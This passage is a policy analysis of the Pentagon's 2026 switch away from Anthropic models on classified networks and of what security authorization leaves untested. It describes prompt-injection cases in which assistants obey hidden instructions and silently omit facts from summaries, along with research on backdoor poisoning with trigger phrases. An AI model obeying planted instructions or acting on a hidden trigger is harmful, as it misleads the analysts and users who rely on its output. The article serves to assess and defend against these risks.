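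The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take up the case, because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. But a win would not put Claude back on military networks, because even the San Francisco court accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

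### The agreements of May 2026

While the lawsuits continued, the Pentagon arranged replacements. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks, at IL6 and what it called IL7. An updated version of the announcement lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. SpaceX owns xAI, which develops Grok, and Reflection is a startup backed by NVIDIA. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle supply cloud infrastructure, so the list does not represent eight new models.

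The announcement is easy to overread. A supplier needs three separate things before soldiers or analysts can use its model on a classified network:

- an agreement, which commits the company to supply it on stated terms
- an authorization to run the system on that network
- a working deployment, with the model installed and open to users

The Pentagon announced only agreements with the companies. It wrote that they "will provide resources" to deploy their products, and it named no official who had authorized those products. The term "IL7" is also unclear, because DISA has no such level. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some companies were still finalizing the details of their agreements, according to a spokesperson. The article described the companies' AI as "now approved" for both levels, which goes further than the Pentagon's own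 text. It also noted that the Pentagon had not disclosed any payments or said when the models would be available.

Some of the eight companies already had authorizations from earlier work. Microsoft had Azure OpenAI on both its secret and top-secret clouds, and AWS had hosted Claude at IL6. For those two, the agreement added a contract to systems officials had already reviewed. Outsiders could learn much less from the agreement about a company such as Reflection.

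The announcement gave usage figures only for GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. The Pentagon wrote that more than 1.3 million people had used the portal in five months and had deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Gemini and Grok were on the portal, but that is not evidence that either model was authorized for secret data.

A working system can also disappoint its users. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that one official got as much work done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems, by the official's own account. The official also said that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's count.

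### What went live, and what was removed

The best-documented change on classified networks took place in Maven, Palantir's system for military intelligence and operations. Analysts had used Claude there to work through intelligence data. In September 2026 Michael told reporters that Maven had switched to other models months earlier. He said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. He probably meant OpenAI's models in general, not the ChatGPT application. He gave no test results, and he had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute.

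Vincent also reported Michael's estimate for classified systems as a whole: "I'd say about 90% has transitioned." Michael did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. He expected to finish the transition by the end of the month. The Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered all of Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days of March 5, or by the start of September.

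In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, and Prensa Libre carried the story in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Belfiore (2026) reports in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said the same on CBS and added that the change had not disrupted operations. Sankar had an interest in saying so because Palantir sells Maven to the military.

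Breaking Defense noted in May that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. The district court found such cooperation hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The layers through which Claude entered classified systems also made it easier to remove, because Palantir's platform stayed in place while the model inside it changed. Michael blamed the Pentagon's earlier position on having been "solely reliant on one model", but Azure OpenAI had been authorized for secret data a year before the dispute became public. If Michael's description is right, the Pentagon barely used that alternative during that year.

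## What an authorization shows about the security of the model

An authorization is good evidence about the controls around a model, which cover logins, data flows, logging, patching and isolation from other networks. An agency can trust the software around a model about as much as anything else on the network, unless the assessors missed something, as FedRAMP's reviewers feared with GCC High.

The same controls reveal little about what the model does with the text it processes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), an article on the national security site War on the Rocks, contrasts accreditation with capability evaluation, which tests whether a program does what its vendor claims, under what conditions, and how it fails. A model can be accredited without undergoing a capability evaluation.

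### A planted instruction

Suppose an analyst on an air-gapped network asks a model to summarize a document from a captured laptop. The laptop's owner expected this and hid a sentence in the document telling any AI model to leave out one paragraph and call the rest routine. This is a prompt injection, text that a model treats as an instruction although it is only part of the material. Developers train models to put the user's request first, but the request and the document both reach the model as text, and the model sometimes follows the hidden instruction instead.

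The air gap stops some of the possible harms.

| What the hidden text asks for | Does the air gap stop it? | What else could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Send files to a server on the internet | Yes | Controls on outgoing traffic |
| Leave a fact out of the summary | No | An analyst who reads the original |
| Copy restricted files to a shared folder | No | Limits on which files the model can open |
| Delete or change records | No | Read-only access, or a person's approval |

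*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a close parallel. A user asked an AI assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contained instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant followed them, and the user saw an ordinary summary. An air gap would not have helped, because the harm came from what the summary left out.

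Limited permissions are the best protection against misuse of internal tools. A model that can open only one document cannot copy or delete the others, and the access controls that assessors already check can enforce this limit. But an assistant that searches databases and updates records needs wider access, so it can do more damage. Logs help investigators afterwards, but they may contain nothing unusual if the model left a paragraph out of a summary.

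Human review works if the analyst reads the original, but then the summary saves little time. People also tend to defer to machines that are usually right. Kane and Chaudhry recall that US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew, after the military had conditioned operators to trust a largely automatic system. The operators were supposed to be checking that system, which was far simpler than a language model.

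A model's security matters more as models get better at hacking, because a model inside the boundary is already past the defenses that keep outsiders away. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that models broke into other companies' networks during testing, according to an Intercept article that the AI Now Institute excerpted.

### AI Now's argument

The AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, has made the most sustained case against putting commercial models in military systems. In one post, it argues that there are strong grounds for a moratorium on military AI until rigorous evidence shows that such systems are "fit for use", meaning that they meet a defined set of measures and thresholds.

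Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) note in *Mind the Gap* that military and safety-critical systems normally require traceability, the practice of documenting everything that goes into a system during development. But commercial models learn from huge collections of web pages whose origins nobody fully knows, and from many workers who label data and rate answers. Someone who controls a web page, or one of those workers, could therefore plant a backdoor. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that attackers can also get around the fine-tuning or safeguards the military might add to fix this. They conclude that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial models.

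*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) adds that nobody has properly tested the models for military work. Aviation regulators approve each aircraft design against specific requirements, and no general test covers every kind of vehicle. AI companies instead report scores on general tasks, which are weak evidence of whether a model can safely help choose targets or interpret intelligence.

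They contrast this with Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), which engineers use for protective equipment, such as a valve that must close when pressure in a chemical plant gets too high. Each level sets how often the equipment may fail when needed.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | How many times it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
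| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Khlaaf and Myers West do not assign a level to any language model. To assign one for the analyst's summaries, someone would have to define the task, decide what counts as a failure (such as omitting a fact that would change a decision), and set a tolerable failure rate. Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to set such limits, and object that AI companies now effectively choose their own.

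Neither AI Now paper mentions FedRAMP or Impact Levels, so neither argues that these schemes fail to do what they were designed to do. But AI Now's argument implies that an authorization cannot show a model is fit for a military task, because the controls don't limit how often the model may be wrong. The process partly addresses the complaint about who decides, since a government official accepts the risk in writing, but the evidence available to that official is mostly about data protection.

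Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, made the case more bluntly in 2025, after the Pentagon awarded contracts to four AI companies. She told DefenseScoop that the models had "clearly not been appropriately assessed" and that testing usually takes much longer than the contracts had taken. Her evidence was public, so it can't rule out classified tests. She also cited xAI's Grok, which had praised Hitler after the company changed the model's standing instructions, as proof that a supplier can alter a model's views. That risk is smaller on an isolated network, where the supplier can't push a change from outside.

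In 2026 Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, she argued that a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also too unreliable to advise the people who choose targets, because they are likely to defer to it. She said the accuracy of generative AI is often 50 percent. Her point about deference doesn't depend on that figure, which means little without a named task and model.

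### How easy is poisoning?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested one step of AI Now's argument in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

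The team trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

The poisoning attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of their training data. Someone might be able to carry out such an attack by publishing a few hundred web pages, if the developer collects them and doesn't filter them out.

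However, gibberish is a narrow and conspicuous result. An attacker would prefer a model that quietly misreports certain facts, and creating one may take more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

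Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether a planted backdoor survives later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that in models of up to 4 billion parameters, a backdoor survived clean later training and triggered harmful actions, while ordinary capability tests did not reveal it. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

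Poisoning is therefore a realistic risk, but these experiments do not show that any model on a classified network has a backdoor. The models trained from scratch were all far smaller than the leading commercial ones. An attacker would also have to get the trigger onto the network, though a captured document could carry it there. The authorization offers little protection in that case, because its controls can stop someone from replacing the weights after delivery but cannot detect a backdoor already in them.

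An agency can also introduce poisoned data itself when it fine-tunes a model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that taught them to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Here, too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. With Llama, this held even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An agency should therefore vet documents collected from an adversary before training a model on them.

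### Prompt injection in 2026

*Mind the Gap* now looks too strong in stating that it is always possible to construct attacks that transfer across all existing models. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

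How often attacks transferred to other models depended on which model they had first beaten. None of the sampled attacks that beat Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A skilled attacker can therefore find some attacks that transfer widely, though not all attacks do.

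The contest rate and a SIL measure different things, so Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5 percent does not put it in SIL 2. A SIL concerns how often equipment fails in a defined job. The contest rate depends on how skilled the attackers are and how often they try, and they can reuse the attacks that work. The contestants also saw the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. An adversary writing an attack for a model on a classified network would have to guess at both, but could practice on the public version of the same model.

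Models have improved since. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker. When OpenAI replayed a set of attacks that had succeeded in the contest, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The automated attacker, which could look for new weaknesses, succeeded in under 4 percent of attempts. On harder sets of attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89 percent. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". An agency benefits from the improvements only once its host installs the newer model.

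The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest through August and reports that Beam was taking part in a public bug bounty for prompt injections. Beam is a model from Reflection, one of the companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an AI agent can do and keeping untrusted text from steering its actions, instead of relying on the model to resist prompt injection. An authorizing official can require both, so authorization could reduce the damage from an injection even if nobody can make the model immune.

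Guarding against a model's own users is a separate problem. In a jailbreak, a user writes prompts that get the model to break its rules. Login controls keep outsiders from trying this on a classified network, and logs may deter insiders, but neither makes the model more likely to refuse such prompts.

### Would a military-only model be safer?

If commercial models are hard to trace, the military could train its own on data it has vetted. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that commercial models pose a much greater threat than purpose-built ones, and *Mind the Gap* urges policymakers to assess whether military-only models are feasible.

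But the same paper expresses doubt that models trained on vetted data would solve the whole problem. They would still make mistakes, and an adversary who could observe their answers might still extract some of the training data. They would also remain open to prompt injection, since they would still have to read documents that other people wrote. Vetted data would mainly reduce the risk of poisoning. It would probably also make the models less capable, because commercial models get much of their breadth from the huge, untraceable collections that AI Now objects to.

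### AI security rules are still unfinished

The controls that assessors use were written for ordinary software, and NIST is adapting them to AI through "control overlays", which adjust its catalogue of controls for a particular kind of system. Separate volumes will cover predictive AI, generative AI, AI agents and AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline Jan2026* (2026) planned drafts through 2026 and 2027 and final versions of all volumes in 2027, if resources allow. NIST says organizations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so the overlays will not be binding unless an agency makes them mandatory.

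In Section 1512 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to go further by adopting a security policy for AI by mid-June 2026 and reporting on threats and protections by August 31 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The report was still outstanding three weeks before its deadline, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued either document.

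Section 1513 comes closer to AI Now's concerns. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that covers data poisoning, tampering, insider threats and the theft of AI systems. The Pentagon must then write the framework into its contracting rules, and suppliers have no new duties under the section until it does. Crowell's *CMMC for AI?*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the section sets no deadline for changing the rules. The framework is supposed to build on the department's existing cybersecurity certification for contractors, which took years to finalize.

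### Who tests whether a model is fit for the job?

The government tests some models separately from authorizing the systems that host them, as in the NSA's security checks for GenAI.mil. Khlaaf's claim that nobody has properly assessed the models may therefore be too strong, at least on security. But the Pentagon publishes too little for outsiders to judge how thorough the tests are, or whether they cover accuracy in military work.

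Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon lacks the capacity to run such tests at the scale it needs. The Pentagon relies heavily on vendors' own benchmarks. In May 2025 Hegseth cut about half the staff of the office that independently tests weapons and other major systems. A smaller office for responsible AI started to build better evaluation processes in spring 2026, then lost staff to buyouts and a return-to-office order.

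In 2024 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The result is old and concerns object recognition, not language models, but the test compared a system with people doing the same military task, which some would like to see more often.

Congress also asked for more of this work. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that the Pentagon had until June 2026 to set up a team to assess AI models, and that the team has until June 2027 to finish a department-wide framework with performance standards and testing procedures. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the team did not yet exist.

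On June 5, 2026, President Trump directed agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to ensure that they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially change a system the military depends on.

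It set deadlines of early September for a policy on AI in national security systems and early October for baseline AI security practices and standard testing methods. White House officials review the practices and methods before publication. Some methods may stay classified, so outsiders may never learn exactly what the tests require.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum pushes deployment far ahead of independent testing, with no funding for assurance and no office in charge of it. This is largely right. The memorandum directs the NSA's director and others to write testing methods, but it does not assign anyone to apply them to each new model. Kane and Chaudhry also say that it requires deployment within a month, but that deadline is not in the published text. It comes from the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which called for adopting frontier models within 30 days of release.

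One proposal is to combine quick, provisional accreditation for models that change often with a separate evaluation that no deadline can override. Independent testers would compare each new version with human analysts on classified data and check how often it invents facts or obeys a planted instruction.
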